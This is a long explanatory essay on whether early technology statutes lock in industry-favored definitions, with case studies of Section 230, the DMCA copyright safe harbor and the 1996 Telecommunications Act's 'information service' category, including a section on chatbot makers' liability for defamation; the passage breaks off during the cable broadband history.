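# Whether early technology-specific statutes lock in industry-favored definitions

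## What a statutory definition does, and how to tell whether it is locked in

A statutory definition is the meaning a legislature gives a term in a law. The first law on a new technology nearly always needs one to establish which machines or services it covers and who is legally responsible for them. Nevada had to define autonomous vehicles in 2011, and Congress had to define stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency, in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since had to define the most powerful AI models. When a technology is new, few people outside the companies developing it know it well, and interest groups do supply legislators with draft language.

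This leads to a common suspicion that companies obtain definitions that spare them duties, and that the wording then stays in force long after anyone would still choose it. The claim that early definitions favor industry needs separate evidence from the claim that they persist.

### What hangs on a definition

A statute's definitions determine how far the rest of it reaches, because American courts follow them even where they depart from ordinary speech. *Jurisdiction and “Definitional Law”*, a law review article, gives an absurd example. If a statute defines "wolf" as a sheep and forbids keeping a wolf at home, then nobody may keep a sheep at home. Definitions have this effect wherever they appear in a bill. The template in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the attorneys who draft bills for House members, places them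 after the general rule, exceptions, and special rules.

A few words in a statutory definition can decide a case. Killion (2022), in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, describes *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. An employee reported suspected securities violations to senior managers and later sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission", meaning the Securities and Exchange Commission. An appeals court thought this definition too narrow for the retaliation clause and allowed the claim. In 2018 the Supreme Court reversed because the employee had not reported to the Commission.

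One definition can serve several purposes in a law. Suppose a state regulates sidewalk delivery robots and defines an "operator" as "a person who owns or controls a delivery robot", but excludes hospitals. Excluding something that the wording would otherwise cover is called a carve-out. Operators must insure each robot and report every injury. An operator whose robots pass a yearly inspection owes no punitive damages. This protection is a safe harbor, a provision that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. If there are few or no conditions, "immunity" is the better word. The law also bars cities from making their own rules for operators. This is preemption, the displacement of local law by state law or of state law by federal law.

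A hypothetical company, Parcelbot, sells 400 robots to corner shops and steers them all from a control room. If the statute defines an operator as anyone who "owns or controls" a robot, Parcelbot is an operator. If legislators delete "or controls", only the shops are operators, so they must buy the insurance and file the injury reports for robots they do not steer. Parcelbot's lobbyist could present the deletion as a clarification, since an owner is easier to identify than a controller.

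The edit also hurts Parcelbot. The company loses the safe harbor, and any city may now regulate it because the ban on city rules protects only operators. A well-advised company would ask for a narrow term, "operator", for the duties and a much wider one, such as "any business connected with delivery robots", for the ban on city rules. So to judge whom a definition favors, one has to check every clause that uses the term. The verb in the definition matters too, because House drafters use "means" for a closed list and "includes" for an open one. If the robot law provided that "operator" *includes* an owner, a court could still count Parcelbot as an operator.

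Preemption is the hardest of these effects to predict from the text. Killion explains that courts may read a federal law more broadly if it displaces state laws "related to" its subject than if it displaces only those "covering" that subject. A federal law can also displace state law beyond what its preemption clause provides. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal statute expressly preserved liability under common law, the judge-made law under which injured people usually sue. The Supreme Court still voted 5–4 to block a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, because the federal safety standard was meant to give carmakers a choice of restraints.

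### Statutes, regulations and the power to update

Agencies also write definitions, called regulatory definitions, under powers that a statute gives them. Often a law has both kinds, with the legislature setting a general meaning and giving an agency updating power, which is authority to change a definition or threshold without a new statute.

A statutory definition is harder to change than one set by an agency. A federal bill must pass both the House and the Senate and, if the president vetoes it, win a two-thirds vote in each. An agency needs none of those votes, and it usually has more specialists. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the process an agency follows instead. The agency normally has to publish the proposed change, take public comments, respond to them, and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final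 rule before it takes effect. This takes anywhere from several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds months more. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China.

Even a definition that an agency can change may become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "supercomputer" by the millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. The Clinton administration kept revising the figure as commercial computers overtook it. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, so revising the figure was of little help, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

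An agency also cannot override the statute it works under, and since 2024 it has had less room to interpret one. Under *Chevron* deference, federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous term. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy read "small electric motor" in an energy-efficiency law to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The association lost in 2011 because the court found the term ambiguous and deferred to the department. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a court today would probably choose the better reading for itself.

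*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that *Loper Bright* does not stop an agency from defining a term where Congress has explicitly told it to. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, seems to go too far when it says that Congress can no longer pass the job of defining terms to agencies and must get them right in the statute. The ruling did weaken agencies' implied power to define terms, the kind the Energy Department relied on for its motors. A statute's failure to give an agency explicit power to update a definition therefore matters more than it did a few years ago.

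### How a definition becomes costly to change

Lock-in means that a definition persists because changing it has become difficult. The idea comes from economic history, and a familiar example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers favored another, according to *Path Dependence*, an entry on the economic history site EH.net. Railway companies were then reluctant to convert a line unless neighboring lines converted too. Legal definitions can become difficult to change in a similar way, by several routes.

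The most obvious reason a statutory definition is hard to change is that opponents can block a bill at many points. A company content with the existing wording needs to win at only one of them, while those who want a change have to win at all of them. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, adds that politicians have little reason even to try, because the burdens of switching come now and the benefits come later, often under somebody else. Pierson's example is David Stockman, the Reagan administration's budget director, who declined to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers may also deliberately make an arrangement hard to reverse, to bind the opponents who later replace them.

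Companies invest in reliance on a definition's wording. They design products to fall inside or outside the definition, whichever suits them, write contracts around it and train staff to comply with it. In Pierson's account, commitments like these make an established arrangement harder to leave. Reformers who propose changing the definition also face a fair complaint from companies that relied on it, even if the definition was poor from the start.

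Court rulings can add to lock-in, because courts and Congress can each leave an error for the other to correct. The clearest example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), though it concerns a reading of patent law and not a definition. In 1964 the Court had held that a patent owner could not collect royalties for use of an invention after the patent expired. By 2015 a broad consensus of scholars thought the economics behind that rule was mistaken, and the Court saw no error in their analysis, but it kept the rule. It reasoned that a court's interpretation of a statute becomes part of the statutory scheme, so Congress should correct any mistake. Congress had repeatedly amended the patent laws and had rejected bills that would have replaced the rule, which the Court took as a further reason to keep it. The Court also gave weight to a reasonable possibility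 that businesses had relied on the rule, though the justices admitted they did not know whether any had. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, had little hope that Congress would step in. "Passing legislation," he wrote, "is no easy task," as The New York Times reported.

Legislatures also copy one another. Aspen Digital traces almost all current and proposed legal definitions of AI to four sources, one of them a defense act that Congress passed in 2018. In its interviews with legislative staff, it found that drafters reused definitions wholesale or with light edits, even for laws with quite different aims, and often left out the companion terms that had limited the original. It adds that terms such as "developer" and "deployer" often determine whom a law covers. Copying does not make the original harder to amend, but when a state departs from the shared text, companies can object that it is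 creating a patchwork. Courts may also apply their reading of one definition to another with similar wording. Killion describes a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court interpreted "compensation" in a railroad tax law by borrowing its earlier readings of "wages" in the Social Security tax law, because the two definitions were similar.

The last way a definition can become locked in is through later laws that rely on it. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel reminds drafters that when Congress adds a provision to an existing statute, the definitions that already apply to that part of the statute also govern the new text. Anyone who later changes such a definition also changes the reach of the added provisions that use the term, and so faces opposition from those who want those provisions left alone. A separate law can instead adopt a definition by citing it. Under the general rule that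 the Supreme Court stated in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), a law that cites a specific section of another adopts the wording in force when the citing law was enacted, so a reformer who amends only the original may leave the old definition in force elsewhere. This dependence is close to what Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, calls embeddedness, meaning that the scope for changing a legal approach depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it.

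### Whether to define the technology at all

One way to avoid locking in a definition of a technology is not to write one. Technology-neutral drafting attaches duties to conduct or harm, such as fraud or discrimination, whatever tool somebody used. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this idea furthest, arguing that general law on injuries, contracts and crime can usually cope with new inventions, while early special statutes entrench incumbents and may lock in early designs. *Kimble* lends this some support. The Court explained that it revises its antitrust rulings fairly freely as economics advances, because Congress wrote the broad phrase "restraint of trade" and left its content to change, whereas a precise definition gives judges no such room. In a more recent example from Aspen Digital, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had to revise its definition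 of AI after ChatGPT appeared, but the definition of "automated decision system" in a 2019 US bill, which did not depend on any particular technique, needed no update.

Technical definitions, however, can make it easier to know in advance whether a law applies. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) compared definitions of AI based on technical capabilities with ones based on the human context. It found that technical definitions better support legal precision but become outdated quickly unless drafters aim them at very specific problems. Some policies require a technical threshold. For example, a legislature that wants safety reports only from the makers of the largest AI models has to specify which models are large. General law also favors those who are already powerful, since an injured person has to bring the case and pay for it.

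### Telling lock-in from mere survival

A definition may also last because it works. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis warn against assuming that every durable choice is harmful. Some early choices persist and do no harm, and others look regrettable only in hindsight, because nobody could have known better at the time. They see an avoidable error only where people passed up a better option that was both known and feasible, and they think such cases are much rarer than the literature on lock-in implies. Their skepticism concerns markets, where someone can profit by fixing a mistake. Pierson answers that politics has weaker correctives, because a legislature that keeps a bad definition doesn't lose customers to a rival, and it is often hard to tell which part of a law is failing. But Pierson also insists that a definition's survival doesn't show whether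 it is useful, which has to be checked against its history.

Three questions organize the looking:

1. Did companies seek this wording over a live alternative?
2. How long did the text, and the courts' reading of it, last?
3. Whom did it favor ten or more years later, or so far?

A definition is industry-favored, in the sense used here, if regulated companies sought it and it narrows their duties compared with a real alternative, such as a rival bill, an earlier draft or a failed amendment. The alternative must be real because anyone can imagine a stricter law and conclude that the actual one favors industry. Companies may also need to be considered separately, since a definition that favors Parcelbot may not favor the shops that bought its robots.

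A statute's text and its interpretation should be dated separately because either can change without the other. In 2010 the Energy Department extended the law to larger motors without any change to the text by Congress. When Congress re-enacts old wording, courts may presume that it also adopted their earlier interpretation. Evidence of lock-in would have to go beyond a definition's long survival. It could include repeated failed attempts at repeal, or a court's decision to keep an interpretation, despite doubts about it, because businesses might have relied on it.

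The beneficiaries can also change. The 1964 patent ruling freed farmers from paying royalties on a hop-picking machine after its patents had expired. Half a century later, the same ruling freed Marvel from paying the inventor of a Spider-Man toy 3 percent of sales. Marvel had agreed to the payments in a settlement that both sides signed without knowing the rule existed. Someone checking in 1965 would have found that the ruling protected small licensees. Most of the AI laws are less than three years old, so we can answer the last question only by saying who has benefited so far.

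## Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor for online services

Two early American laws determine when an online service is liable for what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Act, from 1996, covers defamation and most other claims but excludes copyright, which section 512 of the Copyright Act, from 1998, covers. Both laws have applied to many of the same companies for nearly thirty years, but section 512 has many more conditions than section 230, which has almost none.

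### Two lawsuits and a bill

In the early 1990s, most Americans who went online subscribed to a service such as CompuServe, Prodigy or America Online (AOL), each with its own forums. Defamation law could treat such a company as a publisher or a distributor. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for defamatory material it prints, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory.

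In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), Cubby, a small publisher, alleged that a rival newsletter, Rumorville, had defamed it in a CompuServe forum. An outside firm supplied Rumorville, and CompuServe did not review the newsletter before subscribers could read it. A federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a library and held that it could be liable only if it knew or should have known about the statements. Cubby had no evidence that it did, so the court ruled for CompuServe.

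Prodigy fared worse in court. In 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud in a share offering. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, used software to screen posts for offensive words, and had board leaders enforce its guidelines. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher. Neither ruling bound courts elsewhere, but together they suggested that a service was safer if it never looked at what its users posted.

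Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill about five weeks after Prodigy's loss. They called it the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, according to *Section 230* (2019), a one-page guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The big online services and several civil-liberties groups backed it. The services wanted the Prodigy ruling undone and an alternative to Senator James Exon's plan to punish sending indecent material to minors with fines and prison.

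Congress passed both plans as parts of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A year later the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions on free-speech grounds but left section 230 in place. No lobbyist could have counted on this outcome, which let the companies keep their protection without most of the duties that had come with it.

House and Senate negotiators also strengthened the preemption clause. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the House text had said only that states could enforce laws consistent with the section. The negotiators added a sentence barring claims and liability under any inconsistent state or local law. Defamation and most other injury claims arise under state law, so this sentence made it much harder to argue that those claims survived, though the negotiators' report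 described the changes to the House text as minor.

### The two definitions

Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code under the heading "Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material". Its central sentence bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith.

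Section 230 defines an interactive computer service as "any information service, system, or access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a server. ("Information service" is also a category in telecommunications law.) The definition applies to services of any size and is not tied to a particular technology. It covered AOL's dial-up forums in 1996, and it now covers both Instagram and a volunteer who runs a message board for beekeepers. The statute's central sentence does not require a service to remove anything, even after a complaint, so "immunity" describes the protection better than "safe harbor".

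Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The words "in part" allow for several responsible parties, so the definition covers both the person who writes a defamatory post and a service that helps create it. A company can be both an interactive computer service and an information content provider, in which case it is immune from liability for what others wrote but not for what it wrote itself.

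A well-advised company would ask for the first definition, because it attaches a benefit to a broad term. The second is also broad, but in a way that hurts companies. How much immunity the section gives depends on where courts draw the line between carrying information and helping to develop it, and Congress didn't define "development".

### From *Zeran* to *Roommates.com*

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The ads told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with them. At the peak, he received an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran complained to AOL, which promised to remove the first post but declined to print a retraction. More posts followed.

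Zeran had a good argument that AOL was liable as a distributor. Section 230 stops courts from treating a service as a publisher, as the New York court had treated Prodigy, but it does not mention distributors. Distributors had always been liable for defamatory material once they knew about it, and AOL knew about the material in this case. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected the argument, holding that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the immunity covers both. The court also worried that, if services were liable after notice, one with millions of posts would find it easiest to delete whatever anyone complained about.

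Courts across the country followed *Zeran*, and a House committee approved of the ruling in a 2002 report. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in 2020 that courts had stretched the immunity well beyond its text, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. Congress plainly meant to undo Prodigy's loss, but it is doubtful that it also meant to protect a company that ignores a complaint. AOL obtained that broader protection from judges. The realistic alternative was the *Cubby* rule, under which a service is liable for material it knows about. Compared with that rule, section 230 as courts have read it favors the industry, though the text alone might not.

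The main limit on *Zeran* came from a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about Roommates.com, a website for finding roommates. The company required each subscriber to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, using menus it had written, and then used the answers to filter who saw whom. Two fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that the company was an information content provider for the questions, the menu answers and the filtering, because it had contributed materially to what was allegedly unlawful about them. The company remained immune for a blank box for additional comments, where subscribers wrote whatever they liked, even when those comments were plainly discriminatory.

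(Roommates.com won in the end. In 2012 the same court decided that the housing laws don't cover the choice of a roommate.)

Courts now usually use the "material contribution" test to decide whether a service helped to develop content. A service meets the test if it deletes "not" from a user's statement that "he is not a thief", but not if it only corrects the user's spelling.

### The copyright bargain and its erosion

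Copyright law developed differently because the online companies faced an organized opponent. In 1995 a Clinton administration working group had argued that online services should be liable for their users' infringements, without exemption. Film and music companies then wanted Congress to implement two new international treaties and ban tools that break copy protection. Telephone and internet companies resisted until they got limits on their liability. Each side could block the other's bill, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave each some of what it wanted.

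The part that became section 512 protects four activities from claims for money:

| Activity | Example | Duty to remove material after a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | A broadband company carries a user's file | No |
| Caching | A network keeps temporary copies to speed up access | Yes, once the original site has taken the material down or a court has ordered it to |
| Storage for users | A video site hosts uploads | Yes |
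| Linking | A search engine points to a page | Yes |

The term "service provider" has two definitions. The narrow one, for transmission, covers a company that carries material of the user's choosing between points the user chooses, without changing its content. The definition for the other three activities is "a provider of online services or network access", which is about as broad as section 230's term. Conditions on protection limit the effect of this broad definition. Every protected company must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and must carry it out reasonably. A hosting service also loses protection if it knowingly leaves infringing material up, or if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

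Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a hobby forum. She sends a notice to the agent the forum has registered with the Copyright Office, identifying the picture and stating in good faith that nobody authorized its use. The forum must remove the picture promptly to keep its protection. If the person who posted it objects under penalty of perjury, the forum may restore it 10 to 14 business days later, unless the photographer sues. The forum never has to decide who is right, and it has no general duty to search for infringements.

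In 2015 the Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, began a review of this system. In its May 2020 report, the Office concluded that the system had come to favor online services too much, mainly because of court rulings. For example, courts had let services rely on unwritten repeat-infringer policies, and had usually held that a service that received no notice had to act only if it knew of particular infringing files. The Office recommended that Congress fine-tune the text. It did not endorse "staydown", a duty to keep removed files from reappearing, and called for more study.

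The main terms of the copyright safe harbor have not changed since 1998. Senator Thom Tillis held hearings in 2020 and circulated a draft bill that included staydown, a requirement that services keep removed material from being reposted. In 2022 Tillis and Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill on technical measures against infringement, but it did not pass.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court made the larger change, which was to the ordinary liability that the safe harbor exists to limit. Music companies had sent Cox Communications, a broadband provider, more than 163,000 notices about its subscribers' piracy. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while disconnecting customers who did not pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. Cox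 could not use the safe harbor because courts had found in an earlier case that it did not seriously enforce its repeat-infringer policy.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cox anyway. Liability for contributing to someone else's infringement now requires intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A copyright owner has to show that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to provide service while knowing about the infringement is not enough.

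This makes the 1998 bargain seem lopsided. Broadband companies had accepted a duty to disconnect repeat infringers in exchange for protection, and they now get much of that protection without performing the duty. The safe harbor still limits other kinds of copyright claim, such as those against a company that profits from infringement it could have stopped, and the law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep meeting its conditions. But the value of a safe harbor depends on how much liability companies would face without it, and that liability can fall without any change to the statute's definitions.

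### What Congress has changed in section 230

Congress has amended section 230 twice since 1996 without changing either definition. A 1998 amendment requires services to tell customers that parental controls are available. The 2018 amendment, usually called FOSTA, created an exception that allows certain federal civil suits and state prosecutions against services whose conduct amounts to sex trafficking or, in some cases, to promoting prostitution.

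FOSTA grew out of a campaign against Backpage, a classified-advertising site. Trafficked girls had sued Backpage, alleging that it designed its rules to help traffickers, and in 2016 an appeals court held that section 230 blocked the suit. The Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, at first opposed a change but supported an amended bill in late 2017. The Senate then passed the bill 97–2. Congress could evidently change the immunity, but it took an extreme case and the consent of the largest companies, which could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk.

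Broader attempts to narrow or repeal Section 230 have failed. In May 2020 President Trump signed an executive order that sought a narrower reading from the Federal Communications Commission. The agency never adopted a rule, and President Biden revoked the order a year later. Section 230 doesn't explicitly give anyone the power to update it, and since *Loper Bright* a court would give the agency's reading little deference. In December 2020 Trump vetoed a defense bill partly because it didn't repeal the section, and Congress overrode the veto.

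A redline from Senator Warner's office would make a narrower change, withdrawing protection where a service had accepted payment to make speech available or had helped create or fund that speech. Other members have proposed a sunset, under which the section would expire on a set date unless Congress replaced it. Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced one such bill in December 2025. In late 2026, Fight for the Future's campaign page *Bad Internet Bills* still asked people to call Congress and oppose sunset efforts.

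Many critics of Section 230 in Congress want incompatible changes. Republicans have tended to complain that services remove too much content, and Democrats that they remove too little. A sunset would force everyone to negotiate despite this disagreement, which is why its supporters like it and services fear it.

### Algorithms and product design

Congress has not changed the definitions, so courts have had to decide how they apply to services that choose what each user sees. In 2019 two appeals courts held that the immunity covers recommendations. One of the cases, *Force v. Facebook*, concerned the promotion of Hamas content. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, recounts the court's reasoning that arranging other people's posts resembles a newspaper editor's choice of where to place a story.

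In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether section 230 protects a platform's recommendations but did not decide. It held in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that recommending Islamic State content did not amount to aiding a terrorist attack, so *Gonzalez* needed no ruling on section 230. The next year, another appeals court broke with earlier decisions in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a child who died after TikTok's feed recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, relying on a Supreme Court opinion from the same summer that treated a curated feed as a platform's own expression. On this view, a platform can hardly claim a feed as its own speech under the First Amendment and then treat it as someone else's under section 230. Other appeals courts have not generally adopted this argument,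 so whether section 230 protects recommendations depends on where a person sues.

Many plaintiffs now sue over a product's design rather than users' posts. According to Claims Journal (2026), juries in California and New Mexico awarded more than $381 million in March 2026 in cases about mental health and child exploitation, which the plaintiffs won by targeting design decisions. Meta has asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out one of the verdicts, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). It isn't obvious how to separate the two, because endless scrolling is a design choice but depends on having content to scroll through.

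In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit limited when companies can appeal rulings on section 230. Thousands of suits allege that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use and fail to protect teenagers. The trial judge found that section 230 blocked some of the claims and let others go ahead, and Meta appealed at once. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal because it held that the section is a defense to liability, not a right to avoid a trial. A company that loses the argument early must therefore normally wait for a final judgment to appeal. Another appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

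Defenders of the section think this matters more than it sounds. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight* that Meta can afford years of litigation, but small services can't and will take down users' speech to avoid it. The technology blog Techdirt goes further and describes early dismissal as the section's whole benefit. Under the ruling, though, a trial judge who accepts the defense can still dismiss a case early. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge did so the following month in a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's store.

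### Whether a chatbot's maker is an "information content provider"

Unlike a bulletin board, which passes along sentences that people wrote, a chatbot composes new ones. If it falsely tells a user that a neighbor is a convicted thief, there may be no author to sue other than the company that built it. That company seems to be responsible "in part" for creating the statement, which is all the definition requires. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, thinks it does not protect chatbot makers. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned toward the same view during the *Gonzalez* argument in 2023.

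The best-known argument for Section 230 protection is that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. *Defamation by chatbot*, a Daily Journal article by a plaintiff's lawyer, argues that this fails when the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The article also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and that this has never excused libel.

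A second argument is that it seems harsh to blame the developer if a user tricks a model into writing something unlawful despite reasonable safeguards. Reason quotes the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts could treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". The argument is a fair one about fault, but it does little to support a claim of immunity, because the definition covers both parties if each is partly responsible for creating a statement.

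Section 230's definitions give the companies a better argument. An interactive computer service includes an "access software provider", a term whose definition covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A chatbot that summarizes restaurant reviews arguably digests content. But this only helps to show that the company runs a protected kind of service, not that somebody else provided the words in the summary.

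The answer therefore probably varies with the output. Take a chatbot that answers questions about a landlord:

- If it quotes a tenant's false review word for word and links to it, it resembles a search engine, and the immunity should hold.
- If it accurately condenses ten reviews, one of them false, the case is hard. The model wrote the sentence, but the falsehood came from a tenant, and under *Roommates.com* the company may have added nothing to what made it unlawful.
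- If it invents a fraud conviction, the maker is almost certainly an information content provider.

Courts have so far dealt mostly with simpler uses of AI. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that using AI to moderate posts doesn't cost a service its immunity. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), victims of a stock fraud said that Meta's AI had improved the advertisements that lured them. One advertisement appeared to show a television investor promoting a private group for stock tips (Tushnet 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). The judge refused to dismiss the case under section 230 because Meta had allegedly contributed to the ad copy. Meta's defense succeeded in a related suit, where the plaintiffs complained about algorithmic amplification instead. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost a few months later because federal securities law displaced their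 claims (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

Companies sued over a chatbot's own statements have tended not to raise section 230. OpenAI won a libel case in Georgia in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company that can win without the section 230 defense has no reason to risk a ruling against that defense. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (July 2026), the Delaware Superior Court let a libel suit proceed over allegations that Google's AI had invented accusations of rape and other crimes against an activist. Google made three arguments, none of which relied on section 230: that the plaintiff had failed to plead damages, publication or actual malice.

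No appeals court had settled whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI by August 2026, when Crowell & Moring called the question one of first impression. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from the immunity, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked a quick vote on it. The bill may be unnecessary, because the definition Congress wrote for bulletin boards already seems to leave AI developers exposed to liability by including the words "in whole or in part".

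### Whether the definitions lasted because they worked

EFF credits section 230 with promoting free speech and innovation online, and there is a good case for this. The section fixed the problem that Prodigy's loss had created, so services now moderate constantly without becoming liable for everything they miss. Unlike most technical definitions, those in section 230 have also covered search engines, social networks and app stores without needing amendment. Craigslist's retreat in 2018 is some evidence that services drop lawful speech when their protection shrinks.

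But none of this shows that the immunity had to be so broad. YouTube and other American hosting services grew enormous under Section 512, which makes them act on copyright complaints, so a duty to respond to notices did not stop the industry from developing. People do abuse the copyright system by sending false notices to remove criticism, as the *Zeran* court feared they would under defamation law. The abuse would probably be worse with defamation, because a forum can often recognize a copied film but has no way of knowing whether a stranger took a bribe. The comparison with copyright therefore supports a middle course, such as a duty to act once a court has found a statement defamatory, more than it supports a return to *Cubby*.

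The benefit has also spread beyond the companies that asked for it. CompuServe and Prodigy have faded, while Meta and Google use the same wording to defend products that nobody had described to Congress in 1996. Small forums, Wikipedia and ordinary users who share other people's posts benefit too, and they would find the immunity harder to replace than Meta would. People such as Zeran lose out, because they often cannot find the anonymous author and cannot sue the only company able to stop the harm.

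The strongest sign of lock-in is that courts kept following *Zeran*'s reading while services built their businesses on it and Congress failed to agree on a replacement. The definitions themselves have attracted much less opposition. Even the redline from Senator Warner's office keeps both defined terms in Section 230's central sentence and changes how much protection they carry.

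## "Information service" in the Telecommunications Act of 1996

The 1996 act that contained section 230 also sorted communications companies into two categories. A company that offers a "telecommunications service" is a common carrier, which must serve the public on fair terms. A company that offers an "information service" has almost none of those duties. Congress has never changed either definition. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which applies them, has moved broadband between the categories three times since 2015. An appeals court struck down the most recent move in January 2025.

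### Where the words came from

Telephone companies are common carriers under the Communications Act of 1934. Once customers began to reach computers over telephone lines, the FCC had to decide how far the telephone rules extended. In a 1980 decision known as Computer II, it distinguished "basic" service, meaning plain transmission, from "enhanced" service, meaning anything more. A phone call was basic, but a service that let customers search a database by telephone was enhanced, even if the data arrived unaltered, because customers were interacting with stored information. The FCC left enhanced services largely unregulated but required telephone companies that sold them to offer the underlying transmission to rivals too.

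Two years later a federal court approved the antitrust settlement that broke up AT&T, then the dominant telephone company. The decree defined "information service" in almost the same words that Congress later used, according to the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the ruling on broadband. The term originally restrained companies. The local telephone companies that AT&T had to give up could not sell information services, because they might have used their control of the lines against competitors. (The court lifted this ban in 1991.)

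The 1996 act put both ideas into a statute. "Telecommunications" means transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a telecommunications service. An information service is "the offering of a capability" for doing any of eight things with information, including storing, processing and retrieving it, "via telecommunications". Broadband companies are unlikely to have sought this wording for their own product, since few people had broadband at the time. In the late 1990s, more than 90 percent of online households still dialed in over a telephone line.

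The category matters because a common carrier must charge reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to its network, and pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who might otherwise go without it. But every information service by definition runs over telecommunications, and the act does not specify whether a company that bundles transmission with something more offers one service or two.

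### How cable companies gained from them

With dial-up this hardly mattered, because the telephone company usually carried the call and a separate internet provider such as AOL, which typically owned no lines, connected the caller to the internet. In 1998 the FCC told Congress that the internet provider offered an information service. The same year it classified DSL, a faster way of sending data over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. DSL, as the FCC then described it, only carried data between the customer and an internet provider, and nobody who commented in the proceeding objected.

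Cable companies provided both transmission and internet service. If the transmission was a separate telecommunications service, they would have to make it available to rival internet providers. The New York Times reported that Brand X, a small provider in Santa Monica, California, wanted that outcome. In 2002 the FCC instead classified cable broadband as a single, integrated information service. According to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Classification of Cable Modem Service* (2005), the FCC also decided that the Computer II duty to sell transmission separately had never applied to cable companies, and that it would waive the duty if it did apply. The Ninth Circuit, bound by one of its own earlier decisions, ruled for Brand X.

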